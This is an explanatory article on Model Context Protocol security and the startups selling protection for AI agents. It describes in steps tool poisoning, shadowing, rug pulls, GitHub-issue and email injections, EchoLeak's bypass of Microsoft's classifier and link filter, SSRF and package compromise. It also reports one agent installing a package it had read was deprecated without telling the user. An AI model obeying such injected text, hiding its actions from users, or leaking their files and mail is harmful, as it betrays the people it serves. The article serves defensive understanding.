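# Security startups for AI agents and the market for MCP security tools

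## How AI agents reach tools, and what security firms sell

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools. A tool is any function the software can run for the model, such as searching a mailbox, querying a database or changing a file. The model only reads and writes text, so other software has to turn that text into action. Developers now usually build this link with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Since 2025, a group of young security firms has sold protection for these connections.

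### The protocol and its spread

Developers used to build each connection between a model and a data source by hand. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP's risks, describes how the number of models multiplied by the number of data sources gave the number of connectors needed. Ten models and a hundred data sources would need a thousand connectors. With a shared standard, each model and each source implements the protocol once, for a total of 110 implementations. Plugin systems such as OpenAI's had already set a common format, but they tied developers to one company's models.

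Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released MCP on 25 November 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) presented it as a fix for assistants that could not reach the data they needed. In the first version, a desktop app started small helper programs on the user's own computer and exchanged messages with them, as the software developer Willison described in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024).

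Competitors adopted MCP within a year. On 9 December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund it had co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the non-profit Linux Foundation. By then ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and the code editors Cursor and Visual Studio Code all supported MCP, and developers had published more than 10,000 public servers, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). The foundation reported having 305 member organisations by October 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

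Soria Parra and Delimarsky, two of the protocol's lead maintainers, counted more than 700 million downloads of the MCP software libraries in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from about 90 million in November 2025 (*Two Years of MCP Builders*, 2026). This is the most recent usage figure, but downloads overstate use because automated systems fetch the same library again each time they rebuild a program. Tool calls are a better measure. Claude handled over 1.2 billion of them a month in early 2026, according to ITmedia's *MCPは「AIとツールをつなぐ」で止まらない 共同開発者が語ったこれまでとこれから* (2026), a Japanese report of a talk by Soria Parra. Calls by ChatGPT users reached 98 times their January level in August, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), though a multiple that large probably partly reflects a low starting point. All these figures come from organisations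 with a stake in the protocol's success, but they all suggest heavy or growing use.

### One request from start to finish

An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data. An MCP client is the part of an AI application that connects to a server, and the application creates one client for each server it uses (Model Context Protocol, *Architecture overview*). Suppose a user asks an assistant whether to take an umbrella in New York. A weather example in the official specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), shows what happens next.

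1. The client asks the server for a list of its tools. The server returns one, with the name "get_weather", a one-line description of what it does and a note that it needs a city name or zip code. (Clients often fetch this list on connecting, before the user has typed anything.)
2. The application places the name, the description and the required inputs in the model's context, meaning all the text the model reads before it writes. Tools from every other connected server go into the same context.
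3. The model reads the question beside the list and writes a call: the tool's name, with "New York" as the input. So far this is only text.
4. The client sends the call to the server, perhaps after asking the user for approval.
5. The server runs its own code and returns a result: 72°F, partly cloudy.
6. The application adds the result to the context, and the model writes either an answer or another call.

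An agent at work on a long task may go round the last four steps hundreds of times.

The author of a server also writes its tool descriptions, which the model uses to learn what each tool does and how to call it. These descriptions reach the model without passing through anyone the user knows. They can also change, since a server's operator may alter the list of tools at any time. Under the specification, the server should then notify clients that have asked to be told.

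The approval in step 4 is also optional. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a human "should" always be able to refuse a call. Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, advised developers to read that "should" as "must". According to Gaire and colleagues, human approval is the primary defence against a misbehaving agent and often the only one. It offers little protection when a user has handed over a long task to avoid having to watch it.

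### Where servers and skills come from

MCP servers run either locally or remotely. With the STDIO transport, the client starts the server as a process on the user's machine, and the two exchange messages through standard input and output. The process normally has the same permissions as the account that started it, so unless someone has restricted it, it can open any file the user can. A remote server runs on someone else's computer and communicates over HTTP. Sentry, an error-tracking service, runs one for its customers. Users commonly log in to remote servers through OAuth, a standard that lets them authorize one application to act on another service without sharing a password. A remote server cannot directly read the user's disk, but users have no way to inspect the code it runs.

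In April 2025 Willison wrote that MCP servers were usually programs on the user's own computer. Use has since shifted towards remote servers, and Sohail (2026) set out to measure that shift in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*. Sohail took 179 server addresses from two registries (public catalogues from which people install servers), the official MCP Registry and the commercial Smithery. Only 76 of the addresses accepted a connection, and 63 of those required a login before listing their tools. The sample is small, but it suggests that a registry entry is poor evidence that a server works, and that outsiders often cannot check what a working server would send to a model.

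Registries also distribute skills, which are installable packages of instructions, sometimes with code, that teach an agent how to do a particular job from beginning to end. They differ from tool descriptions, which tell a model what it can do. Since November 2026, MCP servers have been able to supply skills alongside their tools in a test version for Claude, and the online-shop company Shopify uses one to help Claude build a merchant's store. Users have nothing to install, and the skills update with the server, according to Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026). The instructions an agent follows can therefore change without any action by its user.

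### Why text can take over an agent

Prompt injection is an attack that puts instructions in text a model will read, so that the model follows them. The text may be in an email, a web page or a tool's result. When it is in a tool description, researchers call the attack tool poisoning.

The weakness arises because a model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question, the tool descriptions and the results as one sequence of tokens, the fragments of words that it processes. Databases once had a similar problem, and programmers solved it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never executes the data. Language models have no such separation, and Willison wrote that they trust anything that can send them "convincing sounding tokens". Developers can mark some passages as untrusted and train a model to disregard orders inside them, but this only makes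 the model more likely to disregard them. The training can work in the great majority of cases and still fail on a wording that nobody tried in training, and an attacker can keep trying new wordings.

A fooled agent can do more harm than a chatbot that produces bad text, because the agent usually acts with its user's permissions. Agents are given these permissions mostly for convenience. An assistant that sorts someone's mail needs access to it, and the simplest way to grant that is to let the assistant use the person's account. The mail service then receives a valid request from a valid account, even if the instruction came from a stranger's message. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, a program that uses its authority for someone who has none. Willison considered the risk worst where an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and some means of sending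 data out. Soria Parra acknowledged the underlying problem in his talk, saying, as ITmedia reported, that as agents do more work alone, systems must make clear which user an agent is acting for and authorise it accordingly.

Other flaws in MCP servers are ordinary programming mistakes, such as passing outside text to the operating system's command line without checking it. A developer can fix that in an afternoon, and the security industry has an established process for handling such flaws. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the product's owner privately and publishes after an agreed time, often 90 days. The flaw may also receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) entry, a numbered public record of one software vulnerability. The entry lists the product and usually the affected versions, so a company can check whether it is exposed.

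The routine works best when a flaw has one owner and one fix, but prompt injection often has neither. An attack may pass through one company's model, a second company's application and a third company's server, all working as their makers intended. A filter that blocks one wording of the attack may miss another.

### What older security tools miss

Most large companies already pay for endpoint detection, which watches computers for suspicious processes, file changes and network connections. Suppose an agent reads a contract and emails it to a stranger. The endpoint product records an approved application opening a file and contacting a mail service under an employee's account, which the application does all day.

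Web application firewalls inspect web requests for signs of known attacks, such as fragments of database commands. They miss an English sentence that asks a model to forward a file, because it contains no such signs. Messages to a local server don't cross the network, so a firewall never receives them. Gaire and colleagues argue, without testing it, that traditional firewalls cannot inspect the intent behind an MCP message, and their reasoning is hard to fault.

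Older security tools are still of some use here. If a malicious local server installs ordinary malware, endpoint detection has a fair chance of catching it. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol also lets a server's developer mark certain inputs of a call to be copied into the headers of a web request, where a firewall can easily read them. In the specification's example, the header shows the region in which a database query will run, so a firewall could block queries to a forbidden region. It still could not determine whether the user wanted the query or a hostile document had prompted it.

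### Two businesses under one name

Vendors use "agentic security" to mean both protecting AI agents, the business that grew up around MCP, and using AI agents to defend or test ordinary systems. Agents used for defense might, for instance, sort through alerts that a company's security staff would otherwise read. Lists of startups tend to mix the two businesses. Of the ten firms that CRN, a trade magazine for technology resellers, selected for *10 Cool Agentic Security Startups In 2026* (2026), only four mainly protect agents: Noma Security, Operant AI, WitnessAI and Zenity. The other six, including 7AI and Dropzone AI, sell agents that investigate alerts or repair weaknesses. 7AI raised the largest funding round on the list, $130 million, so investment totals that combine the two businesses overstate the money behind protecting agents.

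Firms that do protect agents sell several types of product:

- A scanner inspects a server or skill for danger before anyone uses it; AgentSeal, the one Sohail used, compares tool descriptions with known injection patterns and gives each server a score from 0 to 100.
- Simulated attacks, or red teaming, probe a customer's own agent for weaknesses before launch, a service that Straiker offers according to CRN's *The 10 Hottest AI Security Startups Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026).
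- A gateway stands between agents and MCP servers and logs, allows or blocks each call; Aurascape launched one in March 2026.
- A runtime monitor works on the machine or inside the agent software, where it watches actions and can stop them, and HiddenLayer is among the sellers.
- Inventory products, which vendors call posture management, find the agents that a company's staff have built and work out which data each can reach, as Noma Security's does.
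- Identity products give an agent credentials of its own and limit what those credentials open; Okta, an established seller of workplace logins, has moved into this field.

These categories overlap. Straiker sells discovery and runtime protection along with its simulated attacks, and Noma adds runtime protection to its inventory. CRN's descriptions come largely from the companies themselves, and two products labeled "AI agent security platform" may have little else in common.

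## How connections between agents and tools are attacked

An attacker can reach an agent through its tools' descriptions, text that a legitimate tool fetches, insecure code in a server, or the software packages that make up a server. Each route needs its own fix, so buyers need to know which routes a product covers. Researchers have demonstrated attacks through all four, but confirmed attacks on the public are much rarer, and the best-documented ones came through packages.

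### Hostile tool descriptions

Tool poisoning works because the user usually sees only a tool's name or a short summary, while the model reads the full description. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* introduced the term on 1 April 2025. Invariant sells security software for agents, so it had a commercial interest in the finding, but its demonstrations are simple, and other researchers have since repeated the first.

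That first experiment used the code editor Cursor and a tool that added two numbers. The tool also took a free-text note as a third input, which wasn't needed for addition. The tool's description contained an instruction to read two files on the user's machine and copy their contents into the note. One file was Cursor's list of MCP servers, which often includes the credentials for those servers. The other was an SSH private key, which a developer uses to log in to other computers. The description also instructed the model to talk about arithmetic and not mention the files. When the user asked for a sum, the agent read both files and sent their contents to the server along with the numbers. The tool's code only added the numbers, so someone inspecting it would have found a working calculator with an odd extra input.

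Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its approval window showed little more than the tool's name. Even the expanded view left out the stolen key, so the user approved what looked like simple addition.

In the second experiment, the agent did not need to call the hostile tool. Invariant connected Cursor to an honest server for sending email and a hostile server with another tool for adding numbers. The hostile tool's description included a false claim that all email had to go to a certain address for technical reasons. The agent sent the user's mail to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. Invariant calls this shadowing. It works because the model reads text from all servers in the same context, where nothing limits a server's text to affecting its own tools. The user's log showed a call to the trusted email tool, with the wrong address among its inputs.

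A hostile server can also start out harmless. In a rug pull, the operator waits until the user has approved a tool and then changes its description. Invariant combined this with shadowing in a demonstration that Willison described. The victim's agent was connected to WhatsApp and to a second server that offered a fact of the day. The second server later changed its description to make the agent send the user's next WhatsApp message to the attacker, with the user's earlier messages attached. A long run of blank space pushed the stolen text off the edge of Cursor's approval window, and Cursor hid the scrollbar. The window showed the attacker's number as the recipient, but the only visible part of the message was "Hi!".

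Invariant proposed a repair for each problem:

- Clients could show users the full description. This helps people who read it, though someone with fifty tools connected probably won't.
- Clients could pin each description, which means storing a fingerprint of the text at approval and rejecting any later version that doesn't match. This should stop rug pulls of the description, and Willison also thought them preventable.
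- Clients could enforce boundaries between servers, so that text from one can't steer the use of another. This would address shadowing, but it is the hardest of the three to build while one model reads everything together. Invariant recommended its own product for the job.

Pinning doesn't protect against a tool that was already malicious when the user approved it, and such tools may be more common than ones that become malicious later. OX Security, another vendor, found that 82% of the malicious MCP servers it identified between July and October 2026 were already malicious in the first version it saw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*.

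By November 2025, some clients had become more resistant to poisoned tools. That month, Huang, Huang and colleagues tested four such tools on seven clients for *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026). The first tool was similar to Invariant's calculator. Of the other three, one was designed to record everything the user did with other tools, one to show the user a link with a disguised destination, and one to download and run a script.

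| Client | Read private files | Record tool use | Disguise a link | Run a remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Blocked | Partial | Blocked | Blocked |
| Cursor | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Cline | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Succeeded |
| Continue | Blocked | Blocked | Partial | Blocked |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Claude Code | Partial | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
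| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Blocked | Partial |

The attacks failed in 16 of the 28 combinations, but often for reasons that had little to do with the client's defences. The disguised link failed in Gemini CLI and Claude Code because they run in a text terminal, which couldn't display one. Claude Desktop didn't read the files because its model refused, and a different wording might have worked. Five of the seven clients did not check descriptions, and the other two checked them only in part. Claude Desktop's approval window still made users scroll sideways to see long inputs, seven months after Invariant's warning.

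The experiment doesn't fully support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Cursor ran on its default selection of models while most of the other clients ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so Cursor's poor result may partly reflect its models. Cursor and Cline ran the remote script only when explicitly instructed to, which makes that attack less alarming than it appears in the table. The versions tested are also a year old.

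Their most useful recommendation is to run tools in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. A sandbox that blocks access to the SSH key protects it even if the model tries to read it. It would not have stopped the email redirection, because the user had allowed the sending of email.

In all of these experiments, the researchers demonstrated the attacks on their own machines. OX Security's work indicates that people do publish servers with hostile descriptions, but it does not count the victims of those servers.

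### Hostile text from an honest server

An attacker doesn't need to run a server if the victim's agent reads something that strangers can write. On GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, anyone can file an "issue", such as a bug report, on a public project. In May 2025, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* showed how an attacker could use such an issue to expose a developer's private projects through GitHub's official MCP server.

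Invariant set up a demonstration account with one public repository, containing a Pac-Man game, and several private ones. It then filed an issue on the game, disguised as a request to give the author more credit. The user, running Claude 4 Opus in Claude Desktop, asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, opened the private repositories to learn about the author, and put what it found in a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public repository. Anyone could then read the names of the private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

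The GitHub MCP server alone combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out, which Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* calls the "lethal trifecta". Claude Desktop asks users to approve each tool call by default, but according to Invariant Labs, many choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

The GitHub server fetched an issue, read repositories that the user was allowed to read and opened a pull request, each in response to a valid call. It had no bug in the usual sense, so GitHub couldn't remove the problem by patching the server, and Invariant put the responsibility on whoever assembles the agent.

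Invariant's main proposed fix is a rule that an agent may work with only one repository per session. Software between the agent and the server compares the repository named in each call with the one named before, and blocks the call if they differ. In the demonstration, the agent would have read the hostile issue but then been unable to open any private repository. The rule doesn't depend on recognising hostile text, which is an advantage because Invariant reported that many off-the-shelf detectors missed this attack. But it also blocks legitimate work across several repositories, and it covers only GitHub's tools, so an agent that can also send email could still leak data that way. An access token limited to a single repository would give much the same protection without an extra product. Invariant, which sells the alternative, considers such tokens too rigid.

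More recent demonstrations have worked on live systems. Elad Meged of Novee Security, which builds agents for automated security testing, put hostile text in pull requests to three AI companies' code repositories, where agents read incoming contributions without a person checking each step. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) reported that Anthropic's agent revealed secrets. Anthropic fixed each vulnerability and paid for each report, but Meged kept finding more. By the last round, he could recover secrets with no connection to an attacker's computer and no trace in the logs. In Google's case, a restriction the operator had configured was not enforced when the command ran, and Google rated the flaw 10, the maximum severity, in its advisory.

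Meged argues that prompt injection only delivered the attack, and that the weakness was in how the surrounding software combined two decisions. The software approved a command because it looked safe and published the output by default, and the leak required both. If he is right, developers can do more about this class of attack than Invariant's account implies, because they control that software even though they can't make a model immune to prompt injection. Keeping secrets out of any job that reads text from strangers would probably help more than adding another filter.

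An October 2026 test of the Manus agent showed that hidden instructions can be hard to filter. Researchers at Salt Labs emailed such instructions to an account that Manus could read through Gmail. Manus recognised the plain version as malicious and warned the owner. The researchers then hid a harmless test command in a rare encoding, and Manus decoded and ran it before the warning appeared, according to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*. Manus has since fixed the flaw. Like the GitHub and Novee cases, this was a researchers' test with no reported victim.

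### Server code that trusts its input

A server can also be dangerous because its developer assumed that every request would be sensible. The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin spent much of 2026 reporting one such mistake, server-side request forgery (SSRF). A vulnerable server accepts a web address from an agent and fetches it without checking where it leads. An attacker who can influence the agent, for instance through a malicious web page, can make it send the server an address inside the company's network, which the server can reach but the attacker can't reach from outside.

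*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a June 2026 draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, says the worst target is often a cloud provider's metadata service. This is an internal address that can give credentials to programs running on the same machine. An attacker who obtains them may gain access to the company's cloud account. Attackers can also reach internal databases and programs that accept connections only from their own machine. Anyone can submit such a draft, so it carries no official endorsement.

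Attackers can get around a list of forbidden addresses. A permitted website can redirect to a forbidden address, and many programs follow redirects automatically. An attacker can also use DNS rebinding, in which a domain name points to a harmless address when the server checks it and to an internal one when the server connects. Syed recommends checking the IP address at the moment of connection, repeating the check for every redirect, and having the operating system restrict where the server can connect, which still works if the developer gets the other measures wrong.

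Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases sanitized the inputs that users could control, but its HTTP client did not properly limit redirects, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw. The flaw affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0, and OSV's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026) rates its severity 8.0 out of 10. Google's fix added lists of allowed and blocked address ranges and protection against DNS rebinding.

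JPMorgan Chase made a different mistake in a server for searching documentation. One tool checked addresses against an approved list, but another fetched any address it received. The bank introduced the flaw when it adapted the server from an Amazon project, which never fetched addresses supplied by the caller. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang fixed the same type of flaw. Mohiuddin said in October that five US federal servers, including one for veterans' benefit claims, still had unresolved findings. Most of these details come only from Mohiuddin, though Google's advisory credits him by name.

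He also describes an attack he believes is new, which he calls protocol pivoting. An injected instruction reaches one agent over MCP, and that agent delegates a task to a second one over another protocol. The second agent trusts the request because it comes from another agent, and may then interact with an outside service on the first agent's behalf. Each protocol has its own checks, but none of them cover the handoff between protocols.

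Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec disagrees and regards protocol pivoting as essentially a form of prompt injection, according to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026). An analysis quoted in the French article *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA* takes a middle position. It says that the underlying flaws are old and the fixes haven't changed in 20 years, but that naming the problem may prompt people to design defences. *Otto Support*, a study of three other cases by the security-testing firm Bishop Fox, also describes such request flaws as old web vulnerabilities in a new form.

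The published fixes support the sceptics. Google and Weaviate restricted the addresses their software will contact, without having to change how agents trust one another. Protocol pivoting may still prove important as companies link more agents together, but Mohiuddin's own draft describes it as an area for further analysis.

He also claims that SSRF in MCP servers is structural. In May he predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would all make the same mistake, and he considers the five fixes a confirmation. They are weaker evidence than they seem, because they don't show how many servers he examined without finding anything. Programmers were making this mistake long before MCP, in all kinds of software that fetches web addresses. The internet company Akamai did report a total in *One Is a Fluke, 3 Is a Pattern*. It reviewed about 300 official servers with an automated tool and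 found flaws in those of three widely used projects. The server for the database Apache Doris let a caller insert extra commands into a query, and those for Apache Pinot and Alibaba's database service had gaps in authentication.

Akamai does offer some support for a structural explanation. The protocol leaves developers to decide how a server authenticates callers and what it may do to the systems behind it, and they decide differently. The specification of July 2026 hasn't changed this. It removed several weaknesses in the protocol itself, such as session hijacking, but left more of the security boundaries to developers, according to Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, in *The New MCP Specification*. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, reached the same view from building such systems. (OX Security goes further and says that the STDIO transport itself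 allows attackers to run commands, which Anthropic disputes, as ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reported.)

Flaws in one server can also become more serious when it is combined with another. The startup Cyata found three flaws in Anthropic's server for Git, a program that tracks changes to code. By using that server with a second one that handles files, Cyata could run any code it chose. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws*, Anthropic took from June to December 2025 to fix the flaws, and nobody had reported an attack that used them. OSV's record of Google's flaw also lists exploitation as unreported.

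### Compromised and abandoned packages

In September 2025 a hostile MCP server reached the public. The package, postmark-mcp, let an agent send email through the service Postmark. Its developer had copied Postmark's code and published it under the same name on npm, the main public catalogue of JavaScript packages. Fifteen versions worked as expected. According to Koi, the security startup that found the attack, version 1.0.16 added a single line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. The model called the email tool correctly, and the theft happened in the tool's code. Pinning the tool's description would not have helped, because the change was in the code.

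Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen each day. It started from 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that 20% were in active use, took that to mean 300 organisations, and assumed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. The estimate is probably far too high. The Hacker News (2025) reported only 1,643 downloads in total, and automated systems that copy or inspect new packages probably account for some of them. Koi also described the tool as part of developers' daily work, but the developer had first uploaded it on 15 September, only two days before the hostile version, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), an alert from Thailand's national computer emergency team.

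OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a record from Google's open-source security team, confirms that version 1.0.16 stole copies of emails. Postmark also confirmed the attack and said it had never published its MCP server on npm. Neither Koi nor Postmark named a victim, so the number of people whose emails were copied is unknown.

Users would have been safe if they had stayed on an earlier version or checked Postmark's documentation for an official package. The developer deleted the package from the catalogue after Koi got in touch, which protected future users, but copies already installed kept working.

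Agents now choose packages themselves, which creates a different danger. When a developer asks a coding agent to set up a server for GitHub, the agent has to supply a package name, and it may pick a deprecated MCP server, meaning one its owners have told people to stop using. Glow Labs, the research group of the vendor Glow Security, examined coding sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested such a server. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* reported in November 2026 that in 98% of these sessions the agent appeared to have taken the name from the model's training data. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the old package. Because Glow looked only at sessions involving deprecated servers, these percentages don't measure how often agents choose them.

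These packages include reference servers that Anthropic published as examples and archived in May 2025. npm has recorded more than 17.3 million downloads of them since July 2025. That total includes repeated automatic downloads, but it is still significant.

Glow found four serious flaws in these servers. The worst is in a server that lets an agent operate a web browser through a program called Puppeteer. An attacker can use prompt injection to make the agent start any program on the machine instead of the browser, even though the developer approved only web browsing. The maintainers replied that the code is no longer maintained and will not be fixed. Glow has seen no attacks that use the flaws.

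No single party can easily fix this. Nadav Claude Cohen of Glow told Help Net Security that makers of agent software could block deprecated packages, but every one of them would have to do so. Model makers could update what their models know, but that would be very expensive. npm lets owners withdraw a package only if it has few downloads, and the old GitHub server was downloaded 185,239 times in one week. A warning may not be enough, since in one session the agent read that a package was deprecated, installed it anyway and didn't tell the user. Cohen also suggested that the owners fix the bugs after all, or that security companies check each installation before it runs, a service that a firm like Glow could sell.

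Fixing a server to one release, even one that someone still maintains, may not fix the versions of the dozens of other packages it usually depends on. James Lagermann of the network security company Corelight found a server whose configuration named one exact release but which had run with 15 different sets of dependencies over five weeks. Of its 69 packages, 23 had changed version, including the one that handles encryption. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* explains that the launcher program kept to the named release of the server but did not use the project's list of approved dependencies, and instead fetched the current versions each time it rebuilt the installation.

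Corelight found no hostile code in those updates, but an attacker who takes over one of the dependencies, even for an hour, might reach every machine that rebuilds in that time. Corelight's workstation had built the same release about once every two days, and its MCP servers could reach the company's firewall and other management systems. Such an attack happened in June 2026, when a variant of the Shai-Hulud worm, a program that spreads by itself, infected MCP-themed packages in PyPI, the Python catalogue, and tried to steal the keys of AI coding assistants.

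The problem goes beyond one workstation. Corelight reviewed 35 servers from its own lab and two vendors' catalogues and found that the recommended installation of 23 would fetch fresh dependencies at some stage. The servers were not a random sample.

Corelight's fix is to freeze the server by installing it once from a list with a fingerprint for every package, starting that copy directly and switching off update checks. It did this with five servers and started them 457 times over two weeks, and the installed packages never changed. But a frozen server misses security updates. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day. Lagermann has the servers he maintains checked for new vulnerabilities every night and updates them the next morning. Many users who installed a server with one line of configuration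 are unlikely to keep up that routine.

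## How firms disclose flaws and why product owners dispute them

Security firms found most of the flaws described so far by examining other companies' products. A firm that finds a flaw usually wants the product's owner to fix it and the public to know who found it. Owners tend to cooperate when they can correct a mistake in their own software, but are more likely to refuse when the firm objects to something they built on purpose.

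### From a finding to a public warning

The disclosure of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, followed the usual steps with little difficulty. Copilot is an assistant that searches a company's email and documents to answer employees' questions. Aim Labs, the team that examined Copilot, was part of Aim Security, a startup that the network company Cato later bought. Copilot was an attractive target for a young firm because any company worried about the flaw was a possible customer.

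To prove the flaw, the researchers needed a working attack that the product's owner could repeat. Theirs required one email and no click from the victim. When an employee asks Copilot a question, it looks for relevant passages and places them in the model's context, so a stranger's email can end up beside confidential files. The email instructed the model to collect private data and put it in the address of a link. Any program that requests a web address sends the whole address to the server, including any data in it, and some applications request addresses automatically, for instance to load an image. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes how the attack also got past a Microsoft classifier that looks for injected instructions and a filter that removes links.

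Aim told Microsoft about the EchoLeak flaw privately in January 2025. Microsoft finished its patch in May and Aim published on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Aim therefore waited well past the customary 90 days. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reported that Microsoft issued a CVE, rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and thanked Aim. Microsoft also added the flaw to its monthly list of fixed flaws. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported that there was no evidence of malicious use.

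Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had no update to install or version to check. The CVE mainly served as Microsoft's public acknowledgement that the flaw had existed, which was very useful to Aim.

Aim's publicity went further than Microsoft's notice. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak, coined the term "LLM Scope Violation" for the technique and called the flaw the first zero-click AI vulnerability discovered. Willison (2025) described it as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Both descriptions can be true, because Aim was referring to the lack of a click and Willison to the method of theft. But someone who read only Aim's headline would have thought the danger was newer than it was.

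### Flaws published with a company launch

When it launched in April 2026, the startup Capsule Security announced $7 million in seed funding and disclosed two flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior*. ShareLeak affected Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, and PipeLeak affected Agentforce, Salesforce's equivalent.

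Both were prompt injections. In PipeLeak, an attacker could write instructions in a lead form, a web form where prospective customers leave contact details. The agent that later processed the form might follow those instructions and take unsafe actions in other systems. A company can't simply stop its sales agents from reading text by strangers, because they are meant to read such forms.

Microsoft patched ShareLeak, which received a CVE and a critical rating. Help Net Security reported neither a CVE nor a patch for PipeLeak. The owner of a cloud product largely decides whether a flaw in it gets a CVE, so the public records of two similar attacks can be very different.

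Capsule's product supports both Copilot Studio and Agentforce, so the two reports also served as advertising to users of those platforms. The launch included a free tool, ClawGuard, which adds a check before an agent makes a tool call. It also came with an endorsement from Chris Krebs, a Capsule adviser and former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Capsule says its product can block unsafe actions before they finish. Help Net Security reported no test of the product against either attack, and Capsule's success in finding the attacks is only weak evidence that its product can stop them.

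### The dispute over the STDIO transport

The best-known dispute began with OX Security, which sells software for finding flaws in code. In November 2025 its researchers started studying how AI applications launch local MCP servers. With the STDIO transport, the client has to know which program to start, so the configuration contains a command, such as one to run a certain file with Python. Most developers use an official software development kit (SDK), a library of ready-made code for the protocol, to handle this command instead of writing that code themselves.

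The SDK passes the command to the operating system, which runs it immediately. The client then exchanges opening messages with the new process to check whether it is an MCP server. If it isn't, the client reports an error, but the command has already run. Anyone who can choose the command can therefore use it to delete files or copy keys, and the SDK neither blocks the command nor warns the developer.

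OX first noticed the problem in GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent that let users add their own servers. Any command typed into that setting ran on the machine hosting the agent. ITPro reported that the researchers initially blamed a library from LangChain, a maker of tools for building agents, then traced the behaviour to Anthropic's SDK. The official SDKs for ten programming languages all work this way, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*.

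OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was expected and declined to change the protocol. Nine days after OX first made contact, Anthropic edited its security guidance to recommend caution with STDIO adapters. OX's researchers said the edit "didn't fix anything", while Carter Rees, an AI executive at the company Reputation, called it "a meaningful step" in an interview for VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*. OX told Anthropic that it intended to publish, and by OX's account Anthropic raised no objection. OX published its report on 15 April, 98 days after the first contact.

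Anthropic's reasoning is hard to determine because its statements reached the public through OX. In one statement, quoted by flyingpenguin, it called the design a secure default. In another, quoted by ITPro, it denied that there was a valid vulnerability because a user must approve the change to the configuration file. That argument fits a code editor that asks before it edits the file, but not a website where a stranger can submit the command. Anthropic didn't reply to VentureBeat's request for comment, and VentureBeat considered "expected" the only word Anthropic had explicitly put on the record.

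The makers of other affected software gave similar answers, which flyingpenguin collected:

| Organisation | Affected software | Reply to OX |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Library that connects agents to MCP servers | Application authors must check input from untrusted sources |
| FastMCP | Library for building MCP servers and clients | Not a vulnerability, because the specification calls for starting a process |
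| Google | Gemini CLI, a coding agent | Known issue, with no CVE and no fix planned soon |
| Cursor | Code editor | By design, because the user must accept the edit to the configuration file |

According to flyingpenguin, the similar answers were a sign that nobody had thought hard about the threat, but they could equally mean that the protocol's rules are clear. LangChain and FastMCP build on Anthropic's code, so their agreement with Anthropic adds little independent support to its position.

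OX had more success with individual products. It made more than 30 private reports. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* lists ten flaws, nine of which OX rated critical and one high. The list has only nine distinct CVE numbers because Bisheng and Jaaz have the same one, probably by mistake. The owners of LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT had issued patches by the time it was published. OX marked six other products only as reported and one with a warning.

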